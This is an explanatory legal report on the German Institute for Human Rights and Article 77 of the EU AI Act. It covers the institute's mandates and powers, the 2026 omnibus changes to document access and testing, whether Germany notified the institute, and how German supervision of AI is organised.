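# The German Institute for Human Rights and Article 77 of the EU AI Act

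## The institute and the AI Act

The German Institute for Human Rights (Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte) is Germany's national human rights institution, an independent body set up by the state to promote and monitor human rights. Article 77 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, lets national bodies that protect fundamental rights see the documentation of high-risk AI systems and, where the documents are not enough, ask a regulator to organise tests. Each member state names its own bodies, so the institute's status alone does not determine whether it has these powers or whether the German government notified it to the European Commission as one of the bodies entitled to them.

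### High-risk systems and their documentation

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a small number of practices. High-risk AI systems remain legal, but the companies that build them and the organisations that use them must meet strict duties, such as documentation and human oversight.

A system can become high-risk through product safety law, for example as the safety component of a machine or medical device that needs an outside conformity check. It can also become high-risk because of its use. Annex III of the act lists these sensitive uses, and Article 77 is tied to that list. The list covers software that ranks job applicants, systems that public authorities use to decide who receives benefits, and tools that help officials examine asylum claims. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) also mentions education,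 credit assessment and law enforcement. In all these fields, the person affected may see only the outcome, while someone else holds the records that explain it.

The European Union's AI Act, *Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), determines what those files must contain. It requires the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name, to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep that documentation for ten years. The documentation describes the system's purpose and design, the data behind it, the tests the provider ran and the arrangements for human oversight. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, such as an employer or a welfare office. Providers and deployers must each keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Public bodies that deploy most kinds of Annex III system must also assess,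 before first use, how the system could affect fundamental rights.

A provider whose system is used in an Annex III field can avoid the high-risk category only by concluding that the system poses no significant risk. The provider must then document that assessment and register the system in an EU database. The AI omnibus, the 2026 regulation that amends the act, shortened the registration form but kept both duties.

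The omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026), those for stand-alone systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for systems built into products from 2 August 2028. The recitals of the omnibus, the European Union's *Verordnung (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of supervisory structures in the member states. Until December 2027, the Act therefore does not require many of the documents that an Article 77 body might want to read.

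### Three kinds of national authority

Three kinds of national authority share the work of implementing the AI Act, according to an overview by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

Market surveillance authorities are the regulators that check whether AI systems comply with the act and take action when a system does not. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, they can access a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, request corrective measures and impose penalties. Anyone who suspects an infringement can complain to them. The Bundesnetzagentur (Federal Network Agency) has been Germany's main market surveillance authority for AI since 29 July 2026.

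A notifying authority assesses, designates and monitors the organisations that test and certify certain AI systems, including some biometric ones.

An Article 77 body already has a task in protecting fundamental rights, such as data protection or equal treatment, and the act gives it more tools for cases that involve AI. In Ireland, nine existing authorities receive additional powers to help them carry out their current responsibilities, according to the Department of Enterprise's *Minister Calleary announces key milestone in the implementation of the EU regulation*. The market surveillance authority still enforces the act.

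The Austrian government draws a stricter conclusion from the same idea. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that Article 77 is meant for public bodies with supervisory or enforcement powers in the area of fundamental rights, and that these powers must come from national legislation. Austria's view does not bind Germany, but it shows why the institute's position under German law matters, since a body that only researches and advises would fit the Austrian description poorly.

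### From a parliamentary motion to a federal law

On 7 December 2000 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, voted unanimously to create a human rights institute. Nine people founded it on 8 March 2001: two members of parliament, three representatives of the Forum Menschenrechte (a network of human rights organisations), three independent experts and one person designated by the federal government.

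The founders followed a Danish model. Saitto (2026), in *Functions and Responsibilities of the German Institute for Human Rights*, contrasts it with the Dutch commission and the ombudsman offices of Spain and Poland. Institutes of the Danish type work through research, advice and education. Germany gave its institute no quasi-judicial powers, so it cannot hear and decide individual cases. There were domestic reasons for withholding these powers. The German constitution already guarantees access to the courts against any public authority and a right of petition, and a Bundestag committee handles the petitions. Individuals can also file a constitutional complaint with the Federal Constitutional Court. Politicians and lawyers had long regarded the protection of rights as a matter for judges.

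In September 2001 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights welcomed the new institute but regretted that it could not investigate complaints or conduct national inquiries. The first director resigned in January 2003, about five months after taking office. Some accounts attributed the resignation to an internal dispute over how closely the institute should monitor Germany itself.

For its first fourteen years the institute was based on a parliamentary motion and its own statutes. The Paris Principles, the UN's 1993 rules for national human rights institutions, call for a mandate in a constitution or in legislation, so by their standards this was a weak foundation. The international accreditation committee repeatedly asked Germany for a law. Germany missed a deadline in October 2014, and the institute risked losing its top grade. The Bundestag then passed the Act on the Legal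 Status and Mandate of the German Institute for Human Rights (DIMRG, its German abbreviation) on 18 June 2015, and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, followed on 10 July.

The institute is a registered association under private law, the form that most German charities and civil society groups take, and the 2015 law did not change this. Saitto explains that a public-law body would inevitably have depended on a ministry, and that the constitutional freedom of association also protects the institute from arbitrary dissolution. But its private form complicates its position under Article 77, which refers to "national public authorities or bodies". Saitto sees an inherent difficulty in giving a private association the public power to decide disputes. That objection applies only in part to Article 77, because reading a company's technical file is a much lighter power than judging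 a case. The 2015 law also describes the association as the "independent national institution of the Federal Republic of Germany", which gives it a public function whatever its legal form.

The Bundestag funds the institute's core work from its own budget, provided that the institute's statutes meet the law's minimum requirements. Ministries and other funders pay for individual projects. The institute alone decides how to use its resources, and by law neither the government nor anyone else may give it instructions. A board of trustees with eighteen voting members, drawn from civil society, academia and parliament, appoints the two directors. Nine more trustees, nearly all from federal ministries and commissioners' offices, attend without a vote. The accreditation committee has criticised the number of government representatives.

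The committee is part of the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI), which grades national institutions against the Paris Principles. According to the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency (FRA), A-status means full compliance and B-status means partial compliance. FRA recorded the institute as having A-status on 1 December 2024. The German Institute for Human Rights' *International context* lists the core criteria as independence, a mandate covering all human rights, a secure legal basis, and enough infrastructure and money to function. Under the Paris Principles, each state decides whether its institution hears complaints. A-status is therefore good evidence that the institute is independent, but not that it can compel anyone to act.

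### Mandates

On top of its general task, the institute holds four specific mandates under international treaties.

The oldest mandate in the 2015 law governing the institute concerns disability. Article 33 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires each state to maintain an independent mechanism that promotes, protects and monitors the rights in the convention, and the law assigns this role to the institute. Its staff research the situation of disabled people, regularly consult their organisations, and comment on political, administrative and judicial decisions. Because Germany's sixteen states are responsible for much of the relevant policy, some have given the institute separate mandates: Berlin in 2012, North Rhine-Westphalia in 2017 and Saarland in 2020.

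The institute has also monitored the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child since 2015. It advises lawmakers and courts on the convention, involves children and young people in its work and reports to the responsible UN committee.

Two reporting mandates followed in November 2022. As national rapporteur on gender-based violence, the institute assesses how Germany implements the Istanbul Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on violence against women and domestic violence. As national rapporteur on human trafficking, it assesses how Germany implements the Council of Europe convention and the 2011 EU directive on trafficking. It published its first periodic report on trafficking in October 2024. The Federal Ministry of Family Affairs finances the trafficking work through a four-year project. Of the four mandates, the 2015 law mentions only the one on disability.

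These subjects overlap with the uses in Annex III. A hiring tool can screen out disabled applicants, and an automated benefits decision can harm families with children. None of the mandates deals specifically with AI, although Saitto notes that the institute's strategy for 2024 to 2028 especially emphasizes the effects of AI and climate change on human rights. The trafficking mandate is the one based most directly on EU legislation, which is relevant because Article 77 concerns obligations under EU law.

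Germany has given several related tasks to bodies other than the Institute. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency is the national equality body under the EU's anti-discrimination directives. It advises people who feel discriminated against and can help the parties reach a settlement. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information supervises data protection at federal level and, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *National courts and other non-judicial bodies*, handles complaints and conducts investigations. A separate agency works to prevent torture in places of detention. In other countries, the national human rights institution often combines several of these roles. In Germany, a job applicant who suspects a biased algorithm would turn to one of the specialised bodies or to a court.

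### Existing powers

The 2015 law, as translated in the German Institute for Human Rights' *Mandate, tasks and functions*, describes the institute's work broadly. The institute informs the public about human rights in Germany and abroad, conducts research, advises policymakers, does educational work and encourages cooperation among human rights organisations. It may act on its own initiative or at the request of the government or the Bundestag. Each year it reports to the Bundestag on its activities and the state of human rights in Germany. The law requires the Bundestag to respond officially but creates no other duty to respond.

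Court interventions have become one of the institute's more effective instruments, although they are not in the list of tasks. The institute submits *amicus curiae* briefs (written opinions from an organisation that is not a party to the case) to the Federal Constitutional Court, the European Court of Human Rights and UN bodies. The Constitutional Court sometimes requests them. In 2019 it drew extensively on the institute's opinion when it struck down restrictions on the voting rights of disabled people, and in 2021 it referred to the institute's position in its ruling on medical triage during the pandemic. The institute comments on cases that others bring. FRA's table of mandates has a blank entry for Germany under standing to challenge legislation before a constitutional court.

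GANHRI's *SCA recommendation for German Institute for Human Rights* acknowledges that the institute interprets its protection mandate broadly and carries out investigations, monitoring and hearings as well as court briefs. The political scientist Sonia Cardenas, whom Saitto quotes, was harsher and called it "a minimalist institution". Saitto argues that expertise and access to the Constitutional Court give the institute real influence over how German judges and legislators understand human rights. Both assessments can be right, because an institution can influence courts and parliament without having power over the party that holds the documents.

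The institute cannot take up individual complaints, because the 2015 law gives it no power to do so. Germany's entry on the e-Justice Portal, last updated in December 2021, confirms that dealing with requests from people affected by human rights violations is not among the institute's tasks, though it tries to refer them to suitable advice services. The law also gives it no power to enter premises, issue binding orders, impose fines, or compel a ministry or company to produce documents. Its investigations under the law therefore depend on public sources and the cooperation of the people it questions. A right to demand the technical file of a hiring or benefits system would be a new kind of power for the institute.

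## The legal text: what an Article 77 body may do

Article 77 creates such a right, but the AI omnibus changed how it works. The 2024 version of the AI Act let an Article 77 body request documents directly from the company or public office that held them. Under the omnibus, the body sends its request to the market surveillance authority instead. The European Parliament set out its position on the omnibus in a resolution of 16 June, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on 29 June. The binding text is the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

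The original right of access never applied, because the omnibus amended it before the AI Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026. It is still the best place to start, since the omnibus left the other paragraphs of Article 77 unchanged.

### Access under the original wording

The original first paragraph, still displayed in the European Commission's *Article 77*, gives the qualifying bodies access to any documentation "created or maintained under this Regulation", in accessible language and format. The power therefore extends only as far as the act's documentation duties. *Article 77. Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights* (Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler, 2025) gives the technical documentation and the automatic logs as examples. The fundamental rights impact assessment is also covered, because the act requires it, but a sales contract or an internal email normally is not.

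This limit can leave a gap because the omnibus lets a deployer's fundamental rights assessment refer to its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating the content. An Article 77 body could then receive an assessment that refers to a second document, which the deployer wrote under data protection law and which Article 77 arguably does not cover.

Access must also be necessary for the body to fulfil its mandate effectively, within the limits of its jurisdiction. The mandate comes from existing law. Digital Austria gives the example of an authority that protects consumers in one sector and so cannot use Article 77 to look into labour law. Even when the subject falls within its mandate, the body must need the particular documents it requests. It does not have to show that anyone has broken the law, which would be hard to do before reading them. A request that names a system, a group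 of people and a possible harm should pass the test more easily than a request for the files of every hiring tool on the market.

Under the original wording, the body had to inform the market surveillance authority of each request but did not have to wait for permission. The article did not specify who would decide whether a request was necessary if a company refused it, and it set no deadline for the company's answer.

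The original power covered only the uses in Annex III. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler regretted that it left out general-purpose AI, which can also affect people's rights, and high-risk systems in regulated products.

### Testing

If the documentation is insufficient to establish whether someone has infringed EU law protecting fundamental rights, the body may send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request to organise technical tests. For example, a technical file can report a system's average accuracy but contain nothing about its results for disabled people. The body must therefore read the documents first and explain what is missing. The authority must then organise the tests within a reasonable time and involve the body closely.

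The article lists no grounds for the authority to refuse, although the authority might dispute that the documents are insufficient. The article also does not define a "reasonable time".

Article 77 does not define testing. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that other parts of the act regulate tests in real-world conditions, inside or outside "sandboxes" (supervised environments for trying out new systems), but that Article 77 does not refer to those rules. They infer that a body could request any type of test. On that reading, it could ask for an experiment with invented applications or for an audit of past decisions.

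### Confidentiality

The confidentiality rules in Article 78 cover everything a body obtains through Article 77. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*, these rules protect trade secrets, source code, investigations, and public and national security. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and they must keep it secure and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

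Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler warn that confidentiality could stop a body from sharing important information with civil society. This would be a particular problem for an institution that works mainly through public reports and advice. Such an institution could probably publish its conclusion about a system but might have to withhold some of the evidence.

The rules are stricter when a police, immigration or asylum authority is the provider of a biometric, policing or migration system. The technical documentation then stays on that authority's premises, and only market surveillance staff with the right security clearance may read it. Article 78 makes no exception for Article 77 bodies, which suggests that they cannot read it.

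### Who can act on the findings

Article 77 does not give a body the power to impose fines, order a system off the market, test a system itself, enter premises or decide individual complaints. Any such power must come from other legislation. The body depends on the market surveillance authority to enforce the AI Act, and that authority has duties to inform or involve the body under Articles 73, 79 and 82.

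Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler doubt that bodies will make much use of their powers, because a body that does not know about a problem will not ask for documents. Providers must report to market surveillance authorities but have no equivalent duty towards Article 77 bodies. The European Commission's *Article 73* contains a partial remedy. A provider must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and if the incident involves a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, the market surveillance authority must inform the Article 77 bodies. But the process still begins with the provider, which will not report discrimination it has not noticed.

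Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a market surveillance authority that has sufficient reason to think an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether the system complies with the act. If it identifies risks to fundamental rights, it must inform the relevant Article 77 bodies and cooperate fully with them. The companies and users involved must also cooperate with those bodies as necessary, and the omnibus did not remove this direct obligation.

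If the system breaks the rules, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator does not do enough, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on the national market. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object.

A system can also meet every requirement of the act and still endanger people's rights. Article 82 covers this case for high-risk systems. The market surveillance authority must consult the relevant Article 77 authority and, if it finds such a risk, require the operator to remove it. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified. A human rights institution's judgement may carry most weight in such cases, because compliance with the technical rules does not establish whether the system endangers rights.

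### What the omnibus changed

Readers can easily come across the old text. The Commission's page shows it under a notice about the amendment, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* prints the old first paragraph directly after the new one.

| | 2024 wording | Wording since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the request | The provider or deployer that holds the documents; the body also informs the market surveillance authority | The market surveillance authority |
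| What the body can request | Documentation under the act, in relation to Annex III systems | Information or documentation under the act, with no mention of Annex III |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and machine-readable format, by electronic means |
| The authority's duty on access | None | To grant access, asking the provider or deployer for the material where necessary, without undue delay |
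| Testing and confidentiality | Reasoned request for tests; Article 78 applies | No change |

The new first paragraph is badly worded. The phrase "created or maintained from the relevant market surveillance authority" could be read as covering only the authority's own files. The next paragraph rules out that reading because it requires the authority to obtain material from the provider or deployer where necessary. The recitals confirm that bodies should send their requests to the authority and that it should respond without undue delay, though there is no fixed deadline.

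Without the reference to Annex III, the power seems to extend to documents about other AI systems, which would address part of Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler's criticism. But the recitals do not mention such an extension, and the paragraph on testing still covers only high-risk systems, so a regulator or court could read the change more narrowly.

The new route met opposition while the omnibus was still a draft. The *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment* from IHREC, Ireland's national human rights institution, warned of "avoidable friction, delay, and potential refusals". Amnesty International's *Open Letter* objected that bodies would be less able to request essential documents directly from companies and public institutions. The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), supported a central point of contact but wanted the law to make clear that the authorities'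 role was the administrative one of carrying out requests and passing them on to providers and deployers.

Access under the final text is more limited. The authority must grant it "subject to the conditions specified in this Article", and one of those conditions is that access be necessary for the body's mandate. An authority could therefore examine whether the body needs each document and refuse access to some of them. The article has no procedure for resolving such a dispute, but it requires the two sides to cooperate closely and respect each other's independence, which would make a routine refusal hard to defend.

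The new route also has an advantage, because a company has more reason to answer the regulator carefully than it would have had to answer a human rights body. The act provides for fines against companies that give misleading answers to national competent authorities, a term that covers market surveillance authorities but not Article 77 bodies as such.

How much a body loses depends on its other powers. The recitals confirm that bodies keep any right they have under other EU or national law to request information directly from companies. A data protection authority has extensive investigative powers of this kind. The institute has none under the 2015 law, so it would have to rely on the market surveillance authority.

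For some systems, the relevant authority may be the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The omnibus gives it exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority in these cases, but Article 77 does not specify how a national body should request documents from it. National authorities still supervise most organisations that use such systems.

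### What documents will exist, and when

Article 77 has applied since August 2026, but the technical documentation, logs and fundamental rights impact assessment depend on provisions that the omnibus postponed to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties apply only once the system's design changes significantly. Only the first unit has to meet that date, so the provider can keep selling the unchanged system afterwards without taking on the new duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same. An unchanged hiring tool that only private employers use has no such deadline, so its provider might never have to write the file.

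Until December 2027, a body can expect much less. Some companies will prepare their documentation early, but it is doubtful whether Article 77 covers a file that the act does not yet require. The market surveillance authority may hold information from its own work, for example on the practices that the act prohibits, most of them since February 2025. The amended wording, which covers "information" as well as documentation, should help a body obtain it. A data protection impact assessment may also exist, but the body would normally need a power under other legislation to demand it.

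Even after 2027, the files will vary in detail, because small and medium-sized companies, and now also somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may use a simplified form for their technical documentation.

### An example: a benefits-assessment tool

Suppose a city's welfare office starts using a new tool in early 2028 to assess housing benefit applications. A private company developed the tool and first put it on the market that year, so the high-risk duties apply in full. The tool gives each application a risk score, and staff check high-scoring applications more closely, which delays payment. Organisations of disabled people report that their members wait unusually long, and an Article 77 body with a mandate on disability discrimination decides to investigate.

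Under the old wording, the body would have asked the company for the technical documentation, and the welfare office for its impact assessment and logs. It would have informed the market surveillance authority at the same time. If the company had refused, the body would have needed a legal power from outside Article 77 to compel it.

Under the new wording, the body writes to the market surveillance authority, identifying the tool, describing the reports and explaining why it needs each document. If the authority does not have the files, it must obtain them from the company and the welfare office. The body should ask for the logs early, because the act guarantees that they are kept for only six months and sets no fixed deadline for the authority.

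The documents are inconclusive. The company tested the tool's accuracy by age and sex but had no data on disability. The impact assessment lists disabled people as a group at risk and refers to a data protection assessment for the details. The logs contain the scores but do not show which applicants are disabled. The body now has grounds for a reasoned request for testing, and from this point the procedure is the same under both wordings.

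The authority organises a test with 1,000 pairs of invented applications. Both applications in each pair have the same income, rent and household size, but one includes details that are more common among disabled applicants, such as long gaps in employment and payments for care. The body helps to choose these details. The tool selects 14% of the applications with these details for closer checks (140), compared with 8% of those without them (80).

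The test shows that these details raise the chance of a closer check by three quarters, but it does not yet prove unlawful discrimination. Someone must still establish which obligation under EU law applies and whether the welfare office can justify the difference.

If the company broke the AI Act, for example by failing to examine its data properly for bias, the market surveillance authority must require it to correct the tool or take it off the market. If the tool complies with the Act but still endangers applicants' rights, the authority consults the Article 77 body and orders measures under Article 82.

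The body itself can use only the powers it has under other laws. An equality body with the right to bring cases could take the welfare office to court. An advisory institution could recommend that the city stop using the tool, and could publish as much of its reasoning as the confidentiality rules allow.

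## The official lists: was the institute notified?

The German government probably did not notify the institute as an Article 77 body. Germany has twenty entries on the consolidated list, the European Commission's public record of the bodies that member states have notified. A commercial tracker published twenty German names in mid-2025, and the institute was not among them. This evidence is fairly strong but second-hand, and only the consolidated list itself or a notice from the German government could confirm the institute's status today.

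### Germany's notification

Article 77 required each member state to identify its bodies by 2 November 2024, publish the list, and notify the Commission and the other member states of it. The text on the European Commission's website also requires states to keep the list up to date, so a government can still add a body after the deadline.

The exact date of Germany's notification is unclear, but it had named its bodies by the spring of 2025. Homo Digitalis (2025), a Greek digital rights organisation, reported on 2 May that 25 of the 27 member states had done so. The other two were Italy and Hungary, according to Commission data cited in *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act* (Kroet, 2025). This does not prove that Germany was on time, because the 25 also included Greece, which published its list ten days late, on 12 November 2024.

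The German names come from PrivacyEngine's *AI Act Authority Tracker*, which used public information from mid-July 2025. Eighteen of the twenty are data protection authorities: the Federal Commissioner and the authorities of all sixteen states, including two in Bavaria. The other two are the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and the ombuds office of Berlin's State Office for Equal Treatment.

PrivacyEngine's tracker has at least one obvious mistake, since its entry for Hungary repeats Ireland's nine bodies. Its German entries look more reliable, because the Future of Life Institute also counted twenty German authorities on the consolidated list on 17 June 2026, and the two trackers give the same number for at least fourteen other states.

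The totals would match even if Germany had replaced one body with another. The trackers also disagree about some countries. PrivacyEngine counted three bodies for Cyprus and 26 for Belgium, while the Future of Life Institute later counted seven for Cyprus and 20 for Belgium. Both trackers predate the KI-MIG, the German law of 22 July 2026 that assigns supervision under the AI Act. They therefore support a firm conclusion about mid-2025 but a weaker one about the present.

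### The Fundamental Rights Agency's survey

The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) also collected information about the institute by name. For *NHRI Accreditation Status and Mandates* (2025), published on 29 April, it asked national human rights institutions (NHRIs) and other bodies about their mandates under the AI Act. It reported that 12 of those that replied had a formal role. That count depends on which of them answered and on what they knew about their own status.

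FRA's table marks only ten institutions as of 1 December 2024, a month after the deadline. They are the ombuds institutions of Austria, Croatia, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania and Spain, the Cypriot human rights commissioner, the Danish and Dutch human rights institutes, and the Greek National Commission for Human Rights.

FRA does not explain the difference between 12 and ten. The higher figure may include equality bodies, the public bodies that promote equal treatment under EU law. FRA mentions them in the same passage, but the table covers only human rights institutions. The count could also be wrong.

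The German institute's entry is blank. This could mean that Germany had not named the institute, that the institute did not answer the question, or that it did not yet know. A blank is weak evidence, because FRA also left the entry for the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission empty, although PrivacyEngine names the commission as one of Ireland's nine Article 77 bodies.

Four more institutions have a blank in FRA's table but appear in one of the trackers. PrivacyEngine names the Bulgarian Ombudsman and two Belgian bodies, the federal human rights institute and the equality body Unia. The Latvian Ombudsman was Latvia's only entry when the Future of Life Institute checked in June 2026. Some of these bodies may have joined their national lists after December 2024. For Germany, the twenty names are much better evidence than the blank in FRA's table.

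### Who qualifies

Paolucci quotes the legal test in *Fundamental Rights Authorities and the AI Act*: a public body qualifies if its job is to "supervise or enforce" compliance with the duties in EU law that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. The act defines neither term, and Article 77 gives the Commission no power to add a body that a government has left out.

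The institute must first count as a public body. It is a private association with a public function under federal law. Austria's list suggests that a private legal form is not a serious obstacle, because it includes Schienen-Control GmbH, a limited company that houses the country's passenger rights agency.

The institute's work must also concern obligations under EU law, and at least part of it does. The EU is a party to the UN disability convention, which the institute monitors in Germany, and the institute's reporting on human trafficking implements an EU directive. Its work on children's rights is less closely linked to EU law because the EU is not a party to the UN children's rights convention.

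The hardest part of the test is whether the institute supervises or enforces these obligations. It cannot enforce them, because it has no power to issue orders or impose fines. Whether it supervises them depends on how broadly one reads "supervise".

On a narrow reading, a supervisor is a body that can examine a particular company or public office and demand answers. The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection clearly fits, since the European e-Justice Portal lists monitoring and enforcing data protection law among the Commissioner's main tasks. On a broad reading, a body also supervises if the law requires it to check regularly whether the state respects people's rights, as the institute does under the disability convention.

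An opinion that the Deutsches Institut für Menschenrechte (2025) wrote for the Bundestag shows how the institute usually works. It concerned a bill to adapt German law to the EU's asylum reform. One part dealt with restrictions on people's right to information about their data in Eurodac, the EU's database of asylum seekers' fingerprints. This subject is close to the migration uses in Annex III, but the institute was advising parliament on a bill, not inspecting the authority that uses the database.

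### The case for including the institute

The best argument for including the institute is that Germany's own list includes the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. The agency advises people and helps them reach settlements, but it cannot order an employer to change a hiring system. If Germany accepts the agency as an Article 77 body, it cannot consistently exclude the institute only for lacking binding powers.

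The German list also covers a narrow range of expertise. Nine in ten entries are data protection authorities, and no entry is a specialist body for disabled people or children. Austria named its disability ombudsman, Ireland named its ombudsman for children, and Croatia named one of each. The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency can deal with disability discrimination, but the institute has monitored the disability convention for years.

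PrivacyEngine lists national human rights institutions, data protection authorities and equality bodies as typical examples of Article 77 bodies. Its list has no legal weight, but Digital Austria, which takes a strict view of who qualifies, also mentions human rights institutions in its guidance.

### The case against

The examples in the AI Act support the German government's choice. Recital 157, part of the act's explanatory introduction, mentions equality bodies and data protection authorities but not human rights institutions. Germany's twenty entries all belong to these two groups, if Berlin's ombuds office counts as an equality body. The recital does not present its examples as a complete list, so it does not exclude other bodies.

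The institute also differs from the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. As Germany's equality body, the agency deals with individual disputes about EU law, which the institute cannot do.

Austria's stricter reading would probably exclude the institute altogether, although other governments have chosen bodies with weaker powers.

The wording of Article 77 allows Germany to name the institute but does not clearly oblige it to do so. The broad reading of "supervise" is reasonable, particularly for the disability mandate.

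### Human rights institutions in other countries

Denmark and the Netherlands both named their human rights institutes. The Danish list has seven bodies, including the institute, the data protection agency, the parliamentary ombudsman and the consumer ombudsman. The Dutch list has six: the institute, the data protection authority and four judicial offices, including the attorney general at the Supreme Court.

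The Danish case is especially relevant because the founders of the German institute followed the Danish model. But FRA records the Danish and Dutch institutes as equality bodies, which the German institute is not. The table compares seven institutions, using FRA's survey for their mandates and PrivacyEngine for the national lists as of mid-2025.

| Institution | Monitors the disability convention | Equality body | Article 77 entry in FRA's table | On the national list |
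|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Institute for Human Rights | Yes | No | Blank | No |
| Danish Institute for Human Rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Netherlands Institute for Human Rights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission | Yes | Yes | Blank | Yes |
| French National Consultative Commission on Human Rights | Yes | No | Blank | No |
| Luxembourg's Consultative Human Rights Commission | Yes | No | Not in the table | No |
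| Greek National Commission for Human Rights | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The closest comparisons are the human rights commissions of France and Luxembourg. According to FRA, both monitor the disability convention and report on human trafficking, as the German institute does, and neither is an equality body. Neither appears on its country's list. Germany's choice therefore fits a pattern where governments name a human rights institution when it is also the equality body, and often leave it out when another body has that role.

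Greece is an exception to this pattern because it named its National Commission for Human Rights, for which FRA records neither an equality mandate nor a disability monitoring role. Germany could therefore name the institute without first making it an equality body.

Governments have interpreted the test very differently. In June 2026, the lists for Belgium, Germany and Spain had twenty entries each, while those for Hungary and Latvia had one each. Hungary listed its data protection authority and Latvia its Ombudsman, so even the shortest lists reflect different ideas about who protects fundamental rights.

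The EU total has changed little. Homo Digitalis counted 210 authorities in May 2025, and CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* (2025) gave 208 on 3 December. The Future of Life Institute's national figures for June 2026 add up to 213. By then all 27 states had named at least one body, including the two that had been missing in May 2025, and Italy had five.

### What being on the list changes

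The list mainly records who has the powers. Under the first paragraph of Article 77, bodies that meet the test have the right of access, and the second paragraph requires each state to identify them. The provisions on serious incidents and risky AI systems also refer to the bodies in the first paragraph, not to the list. On this reading, a body that meets the test has the powers even if its government forgot to name it.

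Being listed also doesn't change a body's other powers. Homo Digitalis' *List of national authorities protecting fundamental rights* (2024) notes that the four Greek bodies keep their existing powers and independence under national law. Germany's data protection commissioner took a similar view of its own role, telling the Bundestag that the AI Act does not affect the existing powers of data protection authorities, but recognises their role in protecting fundamental rights and gives them additional powers and duties to cooperate (BfDI, 2026). Naming the institute would thus give it a recognised way to obtain documents and request tests, but no right to hear complaints or impose fines.

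The list probably matters more in practice than the wording suggests. Since the omnibus, a body has needed the market surveillance authority's help to get documents. A Bundesnetzagentur official who receives a request will want to know whether the sender is entitled to make it, and the list is the obvious place to check. If the institute were not on the list, it would have to argue that it "supervises" obligations under EU law and that the government's selection was incomplete. The regulator could refuse the request, and the institute might then have to go to court to get any documents.

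It would be simpler for the federal government to add the institute. Spain notified its list on 31 October 2024, two days before the deadline, and *Authorities protecting fundamental rights*, published by the Spanish AI supervisory agency AESIA, contains an updated version. In Austria, bodies can ask the government to include them. If Germany accepts the broad reading of "supervise", it could list the institute without changing the 2015 law. If it follows Austria's reading, the Bundestag would first have to give the institute supervisory powers.

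## Laws, budgets and practice: could the institute use the powers?

If the government named the institute as an Article 77 body, German law would require regulators to keep it informed and allow them to share confidential files with it. But the government's cost estimate includes no posts or money for the institute, which would itself have to find the specialists for this work.

The rules are in the KI-MIG, the main part of the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), published in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette. The government explained its reasons and estimated the costs in a memorandum to the bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

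### Finding the right regulator

An Article 77 request goes to the market surveillance authority, and Germany has many of them. The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible wherever the KI-MIG does not name another authority. A statement by the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) gives worker management, critical infrastructure and education as examples. The financial regulator BaFin supervises systems that banks and insurers use in their regulated business, such as credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Existing product regulators remain responsible for their own sectors.

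The sixteen states supervise their own public bodies, because the German constitution bars a federal authority from doing so. This exception could affect much of the institute's work, since state and local offices run most of Germany's policing, schools and welfare administration. In the earlier example of a city welfare office, the institute would write to an authority designated under state law. The KI-MIG does not make clear whether that authority or the Bundesnetzagentur would deal with the private developer's technical file.

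States may name a single contact point and, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, may delegate supervision to it. If few do, comparing benefits tools across Germany could require requests to sixteen authorities.

### Police, migration and the courts

A separate chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur supervises AI used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, the courts and democratic processes, including biometric systems used for these purposes. The agency's president chairs the chamber, and the vice-presidents are its other members. Nobody may give them instructions in this role. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027. In these areas too, the federal states still supervise their own police forces and other authorities.

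The chamber does not review whether the police were entitled to use remote biometric identification in a particular case, a gap that matters for human rights work. According to the government's memorandum to the Bundestag, the courts can already review such decisions, so the chamber checks only that the required documentation exists.

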